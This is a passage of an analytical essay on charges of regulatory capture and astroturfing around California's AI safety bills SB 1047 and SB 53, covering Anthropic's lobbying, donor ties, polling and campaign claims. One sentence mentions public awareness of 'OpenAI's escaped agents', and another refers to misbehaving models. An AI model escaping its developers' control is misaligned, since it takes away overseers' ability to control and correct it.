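The accusation against Anthropic involved far more money. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of being aware of its own situation, and that AI systems had begun to write parts of the tools for building their successors.

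Clark's proposals were milder than his imagery. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to force them to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. Suspicious readers could point to his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He also accused some people of spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI was only a tool.

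David Sacks replied the next day with his post about regulatory capture. In the same post, quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), he called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, accused AI safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Reid Hoffman, whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys".

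Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had supported SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared the law's disclosure rules to labels on food and medicine.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks's post a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also said Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. He was therefore openly claiming some influence over the law, but on a provision that protected the companies Sacks said the law harmed.

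Sacks was wrong to hold Anthropic principally responsible for the state bills. A month earlier McCune, who was on his side, had counted more than 1,000 AI bills in Congress and the fifty states. Anthropic had also declined to support the first version it saw of SB 1047, the most prominent of them.

### Shared donors and staff

Critics have good reason to connect Anthropic with the donors behind the AI safety groups. Weiss-Blatt traced much of the field's money to four people, and three of them, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were early investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasted these facts with Amodei's remark to *Wired* that she was no expert on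 effective altruism and did not identify with the term.

Other staff have made the same move as Karnofsky. One explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* and acknowledged that owning Anthropic shares carried "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why someone whose job included judging the character of Anthropic's models would accept shares at all.

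The investments matter more to the charge than the marriages and job changes do. Some donors who paid for advocacy also had a financial interest in a company the bills would regulate, so they would gain if the bills made it more valuable. Whether the bills would have done so depends on what they required and who had to comply.

### Where the companies stood

If SB 1047 had protected the leading AI companies from competition, most of them should have welcomed it.

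| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would support it only if amended; later said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Endorsed it before it passed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public support; said after it passed that it could "live with it" |
| Google | Opposed | No public support |
| Meta | Opposed | No public support |
| xAI | No known company position, but its owner, Elon Musk, said California should probably pass it | No known position |

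Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Meta said in a five-page letter to Wiener that lawmakers "fundamentally misunderstand" the technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

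OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, and Fortune (2024) reported that many people suspected him of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. But OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 and called for federal rules instead. Wiener replied that the company's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Andreessen may have been right that some executives would have liked a federal licence, but SB 1047 did not contain one, and three of the companies he might have expected to benefit tried to stop it.

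Neither bill has the clues on Yandle's list. Their thresholds for training cost and revenue put the burden on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and spare nearly all start-ups. They very probably also cover xAI, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies and xAI merged with the social network X in 2025. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $7 billion a year by the time Amodei replied to Sacks.

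A more careful argument that Anthropic would gain is that it had published its own safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring every large developer to have one would change little for it. In its August 2024 letter, it complained that some competitors still had no such policy or were vague about theirs, and said it wanted to "systematize and incentivize this attitude across the industry". Yandle observed that firms like rules that require what they already do. But OpenAI and Google had similar policies, so Anthropic would have gained little advantage over its two closest rivals. It also wanted each company to decide what its policy should contain, which would be an odd request if it were trying to impose its own methods on the others.

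### What Anthropic asked for

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page letter of proposed changes to SB 1047. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the state should not prescribe precautions. It wanted developers to publish a safety plan, tell the truth about it, and share the liability if a catastrophe happened partly because the plan was poor. The company wrote that courts would not blame a laptop's maker for an attack planned on the laptop, but that developers can train an AI system to refuse to help.

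Some of these requests succeeded in August, and SB 53 later came closer still to what Anthropic had wanted.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No new regulator | Frontier Model Division dropped, some powers moved to an existing agency | No new regulator |
| Penalties before any harm only for missing or ignored plans, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Narrowed, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders | Penalties for breaches of the publishing and reporting duties |
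| 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| No duty on cloud companies to identify large customers | Duty kept | No such duty |
| Narrower whistleblower protection, for direct employees only | Broader protection kept | Protection for employees who expose serious risks |
| A poor safety plan to count against the developer after a catastrophe | Included | No new liability |

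In its August letter, Anthropic described the amended SB 1047 as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company was still worried about mandatory audits and never formally endorsed the bill. When it endorsed SB 53 a year later, it praised that bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

The table cannot show how much Anthropic shaped SB 53, since the governor's experts also recommended transparency and Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign. But most of the company's requests would have made things easier for large developers, including Anthropic. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours strict regulation, complained about this at the time. Its director, Daniel Colson, accused the company in AIPI's *Poll* of attempting to "water it down".

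AIPI had a better case than Sacks for alleging regulatory capture. Start-ups lost nothing when Anthropic won more time to report incidents. Anthropic's request on liability is the main exception to this pattern, because the company asked for a legal risk that SB 53 left out.

### Open models and Chinese competitors

Sacks repeated the charge in July 2026, in a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict these models, after the Chinese open model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei wrote that he had "never advocated" a ban. He admitted that a ban would shield companies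 like his from competition but said "that has never been my goal".

Anthropic's commercial interest is easier to see in Amodei's 2026 federal proposals than in the Californian bills. He called for tighter controls on chip sales to authoritarian governments, compulsory safety tests for the most capable models, and a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on a competitor's outputs. Controls on chips and distillation would hold back Chinese companies that sell a cheaper alternative to Anthropic's product. Amodei may also sincerely believe that these controls would make the world safer, which would make him both Baptist and bootlegger in Yandle's terms. But the proposals came after SB 1047, so they cannot explain why anyone supported that bill.

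### Too close to restrain the industry

Other critics think the link between effective altruism and Anthropic has the opposite effect. Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, in AI Frontiers in November, that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Émile Torres (2026) warned in a hostile September essay, *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, that the IPO would bring effective altruism billions of dollars.

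Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their shares to charity, and many of the likely beneficiaries work on AI safety. This creates a conflict of interest, because a group that hopes for some of that money has a reason to avoid campaigning for rules that would lower the share price, even if nobody at Anthropic asks it to hold back. In 2024, SB 1047's sponsors fought for compulsory audits that worried the company, which is mildly reassuring. But most of the money had yet to arrive, so this is weak evidence of how such groups will behave once they depend on it.

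Hendrycks, whom Pirate Wires had described as central to an effective altruist scheme, made a related argument in an essay for AI Frontiers. He warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs.

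## Whether the support for the bills was genuine

In September 2024 the sponsors of SB 1047 counted 77 per cent of California's voters as part of their coalition, citing a poll that one of them had commissioned. A month earlier the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had publicised a poll that put support at 28 per cent. Sampling error cannot explain a gap of 49 points. The two pollsters had described the bill to respondents so differently that it sounded like two different bills.

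### How the question changed the answer

The CAIS Action Fund commissioned the first poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), as Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect. Interviewers described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful AI systems and add safeguards against catastrophe. Economic Security Project Action, the national group behind another of the bill's sponsors, used nearly the same words in its YouGov poll that September, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

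The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours strict regulation, ran its own series of polls. Its July questions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The pollster Adam Rosenblatt reported the Chamber's results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, then wrote new questions with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, and published the answers in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

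| Poll (2024) | Commissioned or run by | Case for the bill in the question | Case against it in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| May, 800 likely voters | CAIS Action Fund, a sponsor | Tests and safeguards to prevent financial disruption, blackouts and biological weapons | None | 77% | Not stated |
| July, 1,000 Californians | AIPI | Future models may help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Fear-mongering, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
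| August, 1,005 likely voters | California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | None | A new state agency, huge fines for small start-ups, jobs leaving California | 28% | 46% |
| September, 1,018 likely voters | AIPI with Dean Ball | Future models may help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Power concentrated in a few companies, harm to open-source AI, competition and safety research | 62% | 25% |
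| September, 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Economic Security Project Action | Same as in May | None | 78% | 12% |

The Chamber's question was the worst of these because part of it was false. The Chamber warned respondents that "small startup companies" might face tens of millions of dollars in fines, but the bill applied only to developers who spent at least $10 million, and usually more than $100 million, on training a single model. The bill did still include the new agency, the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener later dropped. Just before the question, the Chamber also told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

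A spokeswoman for the Chamber told Lovely that the question used the bill's language about penalties. Wiener called the question the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen. The poll was a real survey with a loaded question, whereas a push poll, strictly speaking, is a fake survey that campaigners use to spread a message to as many voters as possible. Lovely is an effective altruist, according to Astral Codex Ten, but the wording he printed matches Rosenblatt's memo.

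The sponsors' question was hardly neutral either, though it had no error of that kind. Few people will oppose "reasonable safeguards" against biological weapons if they are not told of any drawbacks. The YouGov poll's second question was whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option. Eighty per cent chose "sign it", and the sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, put that figure in the headline of its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Most respondents lived outside California.

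The best evidence is the poll that Colson and Ball wrote together, since each had a reason to object to wording that helped the other side. It found 62 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against, close to AIPI's own July result. The order of the arguments doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the opponents' arguments came last in July and the supporters' came last in September. Fifty-three per cent of Republicans and 68 per cent of Democrats supported the bill.

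### Support for a bill that few people had studied

A poll about an unfamiliar bill measures how people react to a description they have just read. In 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of Americans would give an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. Neither AIPI in its July poll on SB 1047 nor the Chamber in its August poll asked respondents whether they had heard of the bill.

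Answers to AIPI's July poll suggest that many people did not hold their views strongly. Only 22 per cent were unsure whether they supported the bill, but 38 per cent were unsure whether their legislators should vote for it. In addition, 47 per cent said a legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to their own vote. AIPI acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other issues. It also says it exists to "both gauge and shape public opinion", so its polls deserve the same caution as the Chamber's.

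The joint poll also suggests that support was soft. When Colson and Ball gave longer arguments from each side, supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 26. When they named prominent people on each side, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the lead fell to 15 points (48 to 33). A well-funded campaign against the bill could probably have narrowed the lead further if the question had gone to a public vote.

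Supporters therefore claimed too much. In *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*, the AI Policy Institute called its early August result, 65 per cent in favour, an "undeniable public mandate". But the polls are evidence against the claim that the sponsors were pushing a law the public would have rejected. Most Californians who read a fair summary liked the idea, and the only poll that found a plurality against it misdescribed the bill.

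In May 2025 the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the polling firm Echelon Insights reported a similar pattern on preemption, with strong opposition in both parties to the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws (Common Sense Media, *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 2025). Common Sense Media was campaigning against the ban, so it too had an interest in the result, though its concerns differed from those of the AI safety groups.

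### Sacks and the 39 per cent

Critics can accept these polls and still argue that rich donors created the opinions in them, as David Sacks did in November 2025. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents but only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Roytburg reported that Sacks took the difference as evidence of what "propaganda money" had done to the American debate.

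His percentages match a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which Stanford University's *AI Index* reprinted the following year. In an earlier Ipsos survey, published in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents and 35 per cent of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in answer to the same question. By the 2024 survey the gap had grown from 43 points to 44, and Americans had become slightly more optimistic. The answers to this question therefore give no evidence that donors were turning Americans against AI during those years.

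Donors spent most of the grant money on research and on persuading elite institutions, and turned to mass audiences later. This weakens a reply Sacks could make, that the grants began around 2014 and so had already shaped public opinion by 2022. The Future of Life Institute started a programme to pay for online videos and other content about AI safety only in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The programme may well influence opinion in future, but it began after Ipsos collected the answers Sacks quoted. Americans' views were also not unusual for a rich country. In the same 2024 survey, the share seeing more benefits was 40 per cent in Canada and 36 per cent in the Netherlands.

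Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

| Year of Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---:|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

The jump in concern between December 2022 and August 2023 is the best evidence for some version of Sacks's claim. In those months the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, and CAIS organised a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Both received extensive press coverage, and both organisations relied largely on donations from a few rich people. But tens of millions of people also tried ChatGPT in those months, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the CAIS statement. Pew's figures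 can't separate these causes, but in them concern stopped rising after 2023, although the donors went on spending.

The Chamber's pollster, Rosenblatt, did not find the California public hostile to AI either. Before mentioning the bill, he asked likely voters for their general view of AI, and 33 per cent were positive and 26 per cent negative.

Matthew Adelstein, the student who defended effective altruism to Roytburg, pointed out that the public mostly had different worries from the donors. "People are worried about cheating, bias, job loss," he said. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also lists job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the public's main worries. This is a good reply to the charge of propaganda, because these are not the worries that a billion-dollar campaign about extinction would have promoted. It also limits what the safety groups can claim,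 because people who dislike AI for those reasons don't necessarily support a bill about biological weapons.

Adelstein's reply was weaker by late 2026. Forlini cited a recent Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She also observed that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since Trump's officials began attacking effective altruists. By then people had heard about OpenAI's escaped agents, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued loud warnings of their own, so the figure can be explained without a secret campaign. Years of donor-funded argument may have made the public readier to believe those warnings. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who had seen the funded material with similar people who had not.

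### Who endorsed SB 1047

More than 100 organisations and companies had endorsed SB 1047 by mid-September 2024, according to Economic Security Project Action. The sponsors also counted more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, over 70 academics and over 180 artists among the bill's supporters. They reported more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office and 7,000 petition signatures, which is respectable for a technical bill but tiny in a state of 39 million people.

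If the bill had been astroturf, most of these endorsers should have depended on the same donors.

| Endorser | Money from effective altruist donors | Other interests and motives |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS and Encode, sponsors | $12.5 million from Open Philanthropy to CAIS; Encode now lists Jaan Tallinn's fund among its supporters | Both exist to campaign or do research on AI |
| Unions, including SEIU California, SAG-AFTRA and the Iron Workers | None shown | Members' jobs, and for actors control of their voices and likenesses |
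| Hollywood artists | None shown, though the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt is a long-time effective altruist | Mixed; some feared catastrophe and some disliked AI in general |
| Employees of AI companies | Mostly salaries from companies the bill would regulate | Many have social ties to effective altruism |
| Geoffrey Hinton | None shown | Left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers |
| Yoshua Bengio | $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy to his Montreal institute in 2017, for safety research | Already one of the most cited computer scientists |
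| Elon Musk | None; he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute himself | Owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI |
| Latino Community Foundation | None shown | Its own poll found 75 per cent support among Latino voters |

"None shown" means only that the bill's critics have not identified a grant. Some of these groups could have received money that nobody has traced. But the unions have millions of members and get most of their money from dues, so they did not need a donor to take a position. The employees are harder to dismiss as hired supporters, because many worked for OpenAI, Google or Meta, which opposed the bill, and owned shares that would have lost value if it had harmed the industry.

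Within the coalition, the youth groups are the weakest evidence of independent support. The sponsors listed more than 100 youth leaders, but Encode, the main youth organisation involved, was itself a sponsor. Counting its allies as a separate constituency makes the coalition look wider than it was.

Ball made a different objection after the veto, which Astral Codex Ten quoted. Encode had recruited more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, to support the bill. Ball wrote that they did not know much about catastrophic risk and that some even dismissed the possibility. He thought they supported the bill "not because they care about catastrophic risk, but because they do not like AI".

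Ball was at least partly right. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, similarly read the actors' union's letter to Newsom as coming from people who were worried about AI copying their voices and would back almost any bill against it. People in the entertainment business showed more interest in catastrophe in a later open letter. But Ball's objection weakens the astroturfing charge, because actors who had their own reasons to resent AI did not need effective altruists to give them one. The actors' support cannot add weight to the scientific claim that AI might cause a catastrophe. Sponsors of ordinary bills also collect allies with different motives, and legislators are used to working out which of them care about the main provision.

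### Humans First

The accusation returned in 2026 against a group that sought to recruit the general public. In January, Oliver Zhang, the managing director of CAIS, and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated Humans First in California. Its organisers included Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris. Joe Allen, a former correspondent on Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, was a co-founder. The group was formed well after the veto of SB 1047, so it is not evidence of whether support for that bill was genuine, but CAIS was one of the bill's sponsors.

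In March, Sacks shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a fake grassroots movement, built to sell effective altruist regulation to conservatives. It pointed out that the group's website did not mention the CAIS employees who had founded it. Sacks shared the essay while Humans First was holding a meeting of about 75 people in a Manhattan church, and his post received more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

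Schachtel was right about the founders and about CAIS's funding from Dustin Moskovitz. Jeremy Ornstein, a Humans First organiser, told NBC News that CAIS had incubated the group and given it a loan, which it would repay from donations. Another organiser gave a Spitfire News reporter the same account of the group's origins when she asked at the church. The group acknowledged its origins when asked but did not disclose them on its website.

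Humans First campaigns against the influence of big money, so it should be willing to say how large the loan was. But in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* (August 2026), Kremer declined to give the amount and said the group had still not repaid it. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which the article discloses.

Kremer also told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that Moskovitz had not given CAIS money for several years, which fits the exit grant of October 2023. She said that Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined. That is harder to believe, because Brendan Steinhauser, who recommended her at the start of 2026, told Transformer that CAIS staff had asked him who could lead the conservative side.

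In April the group dropped its left-wing half, made Kremer its chair and began to call itself a conservative organisation. Critics were still not satisfied, and the Daily Wire reported that it used Action Network, an organising platform that markets itself to progressives. Conservative outlets disowned the group, and people familiar with the administration told Axios that it had no influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). A choice of software is poor evidence of who controls an organisation. Kremer's history is better evidence, and it suggests that progressives did not control the group. She had campaigned for Trump since his first run, and she was still a member of the Republican National Committee in September, when she launched a bus tour against data centres (Talcott, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, 2026).

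The people at Humans First's events were real. Logan Dobson, a Republican consultant, claimed, apparently wrongly, that a photograph of its protesters was AI-generated. At a Manhattan meeting, Spitfire News met an engineering student worried about entry-level jobs and a therapist whose patients were taking their dilemmas to chatbots. In July, more than 30 people protested against a planned data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Renee Spaziani, a resident who helped organise the protest, learned only that day who Kremer was. The others who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

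The Kenilworth protesters would have opposed the data centre even without CAIS, so their opposition wasn't astroturfed. But a national group that adds them to its "National Day of Protest" can make a local dispute over land and electricity look like support for AI safety laws, and observers should not count it as such. Schachtel partly concedes that the organisers had real supporters. He wrote of the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who had signed a related declaration on AI, that the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." Most political organisers also recruit people who already share their views.

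Humans First was a top-down project in its first months, so its claim at the time to be a grassroots group was misleading. It does not meet the full definition of astroturf, because people could find out who its first backer was and the anger it drew on did not depend on the loan.

### A cult, or an echo chamber

In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen compared people who fear AI to apocalyptic cults throughout Western history and argued that such extreme beliefs should not determine the law. Other opponents of AI regulation picked up the word "cult". The *All-In* podcast put "EA Cult Returns" in the title of its May 2025 episode. Forlini reported that in September 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Adelstein laughed off the charge in his interview with Roytburg, saying that a group devoted to saving 50,000 lives a year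 "would be some cult".

"Cult" suggests obedience to a leader and punishment for dissent, but the movement's critics have offered little evidence of either. They have a stronger case for calling it narrow. Forlini cited a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left, 69 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white, with an average age of 32. People who are this similar, read the same writers and often apply to the same funders can easily make the same mistakes.

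The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, in which people do not hear opposing views, from echo chambers, in which they hear them but have learned in advance to distrust whoever holds them. AI safety advocates do not fit the description of an echo chamber well. AIPI wrote a poll with one of the bill's best-known critics, and Astral Codex Ten quoted the same critic at length and replied to him. Advocates also disagree in public about effective altruism itself. In answer to Schachtel, CAIS wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", and Williams wants humanists to take over the lead from the movement. CAIS had an obvious reason to distance itself from effective altruism that week, but a disciplined cult would not have allowed it to do so.

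The word "doomer" can create an echo chamber. Someone who has come to believe that experts worried about AI are cultists or paid to worry has a reason to ignore the next such expert before hearing the argument. Supporters of the bills also give people a reason to ignore critics when they treat every objection as the work of Andreessen's firm.

### When five endorsements count as one

The echo-chamber charge also contains a serious argument about evidence. If many experts endorse a bill but all rely on one source, their number should count for less. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explains why in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), a paper on how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree.

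Alvin Goldman asked how much evidence a second believer adds once we know what the first believes. If a guru's followers accept whatever he says, they will agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence for his claim. Once one expert has accepted a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. He can rely partly on the first expert, as long as he would sometimes have caught the first expert's mistake.

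Under Bayes' rule, an endorsement changes the odds that AI is dangerous enough to justify a bill like SB 1047. The new odds equal the old odds times the chance that the person would endorse the bill if AI were that dangerous, divided by the chance that they would endorse it if AI were not.

Suppose each of five experts, judging alone, would endorse the bill 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. Each endorsement then doubles the odds that the danger is real, so five independent endorsements multiply the odds by 32 (2⁵). If four of the experts copy the first, their endorsements add no evidence, and all five together only double the odds.

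Most real cases fall between these. Suppose the other four copy the first expert half the time and think for themselves the other half. Once the first has endorsed, each of them will endorse with a probability of 80 per cent if the danger is real (half of 100 plus half of 60) and 65 per cent if it is not (half of 100 plus half of 30). The ratio for each is about 1.23, and all five together multiply the odds by about 4.6. For a reader who starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real, the results are:

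| How the other four decide | Odds multiplied by | Reader's new probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each judges independently | 32 | 89% |
| Each copies half the time | 4.6 | 53% |
| Each always copies | 2 | 33% |

Even partial copying removes most of the value of a long list of names, so critics' objections to such lists deserve an answer.

Shared funding can make endorsements weaker evidence for a claim in two ways. A recipient may say what the funder wants to hear, whether or not it is true. Or the funder may choose people who already agree, as Open Philanthropy did when it initially favored fellows who shared its priorities. Those people may be sincere and may have reached their conclusions independently, but their number reflects the funder's budget more than the state of expert opinion.

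But having or lacking a common donor does not show whether people copied one another. OpenAI took $30 million from Open Philanthropy and still opposed SB 1047. Musk took none, yet he endorsed the bill days after discussing it with Dan Hendrycks, his company's safety adviser. Musk had been warning about AI for a decade, so he was not simply repeating Hendrycks, but his endorsement and CAIS's should count as rather less than two independent endorsements. Hinton's support is closer to independent, since he had spent his career building the technology and gave up a job at Google to criticise it.

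None of this can show that the danger is imaginary. Even in the worst case in the table, the five endorsements double the odds. A reader who discards a copied endorsement should return to the estimate that the remaining evidence supports, not go below it. Critics who argue that the concern is false need evidence that would be more likely if it were false, such as a failed prediction or a flaw in the reasoning. Funding could provide such evidence in the unusual case where donors offered experts large sums to endorse the concern and hardly anyone accepted. Hinton, Bengio and over 100 employees of AI companies are on the list, so nobody can say that happened here.

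Counting statements can also overstate expert opposition to the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. The eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom cited her article prominently, and so did Pelosi in her own statement the next day. Counting all three as separate expert judgements would count Li's more than once. According to a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted, Li had also founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which neither her article nor the politicians mentioned. That investment is a reason to check her argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong. Her claim about the kill switch was wrong because Wiener had already limited the shutdown duty to copies that a developer still controlled.

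## The opponents' campaigns and their funders

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that had invested in Li's start-up, ran the loudest campaign against SB 1047. In June 2024 one of its partners used the firm's podcast to ask Californians to read the bill, call their Assembly members and complain online. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, wanted legislators to hear "just how little support this bill has" among founders and academics. The bill's sponsors ran a similar effort in support of it, and later reported more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office. Both campaigns would count as astroturfing under a definition that includes solicited calls.

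### Who ran the campaign against SB 1047

a16z mostly campaigned under its own name, through podcasts, letters, social media posts and a website. It did not hide its interest either. In a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a legal letter to Scott Wiener, the firm said its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign, reported that it also hired one of Governor Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. This was well-funded lobbying, but the public could see who was behind it.

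Y Combinator also openly organised a letter signed by more than 140 start-ups, many of which it had probably funded. Their worries may still be sincere, since founders have their own reasons to dislike a new source of liability. But a legislator who discounts a dozen groups because Open Philanthropy funds them all should also discount signatures collected by a single investor.

The Chamber of Progress, which ran a petition against the bill, comes closer to being a front group. It is a trade group whose corporate partners have included Amazon, Apple, Google and a16z. The partners are listed on its website but can't be guessed from its name, so someone who signed without looking them up could easily have taken the petition for a citizens' campaign. Companies can also use trade groups to oppose a bill without putting their own names on the letter.

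### Could developers go to jail?

The most notorious claim came from Y Combinator's letter, which said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

The claim referred to a real clause in the bill, which in the summer of 2024 required a developer to send the state a certification signed under penalty of perjury. The developer had to describe the critical harms its model might reasonably cause or enable, and assess the risk that its safety protocol would fail to prevent them. Perjury in California means wilfully swearing to something important that you know is false, so a company that honestly but wrongly judged its model safe would not have committed it.

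In an open letter of 1 July 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener called the claim that developers could go to jail "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that neither good-faith mistakes nor wrong predictions about a model are perjury.

a16z replied on 2 August. Its letter said that the legal standard was "willfulness", which it defined as a willingness to commit the act together with knowledge of the facts in question. It then argued that executives would have to make judgement calls about uncertain risks and might face prosecution for leaving out some dire consequence, however unlikely. That conclusion doesn't follow from the firm's own definition, because someone who did not foresee a consequence had no knowledge of it to conceal.

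a16z argued more persuasively that the threat of a criminal penalty would lead companies' lawyers to recommend listing every conceivable danger, leaving the state with long documents that contained little useful information. It cited research on financial disclosure, which found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure led analysts to make worse decisions. California's Penal Code gives this worry some support. It treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one the speaker knows to be false, so a careful lawyer would add qualifications.

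The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, listed the jail claim among several misrepresentations of the bill. That is a correct description of Y Combinator's sentence but would be unfair to a16z's legal letter, which objected to the perjury clause on grounds a reasonable lawyer could share. Wiener removed the perjury penalty later in August, so the opponents got the change they wanted even though the best-known description of the clause was false.

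### Errors and legitimate disagreements

The same campaign mixed false statements with arguable ones.

| Opponents' claim | What the bill provided | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove that their models "can't possibly" be used for dangerous purposes (a16z podcast) | "Reasonable assurance", which the text distinguished from full or practical certainty | False |
| The shutdown duty would amount to a ban on open-source models (Y Combinator) | After an amendment, the duty clearly covered only copies the developer controlled | False as a reading of the amended text |
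| Modifying an existing model could bring start-ups under the bill (a16z letter) | In early August, a computing threshold for such retraining but no minimum cost | Defensible; the final text added a $10 million minimum |
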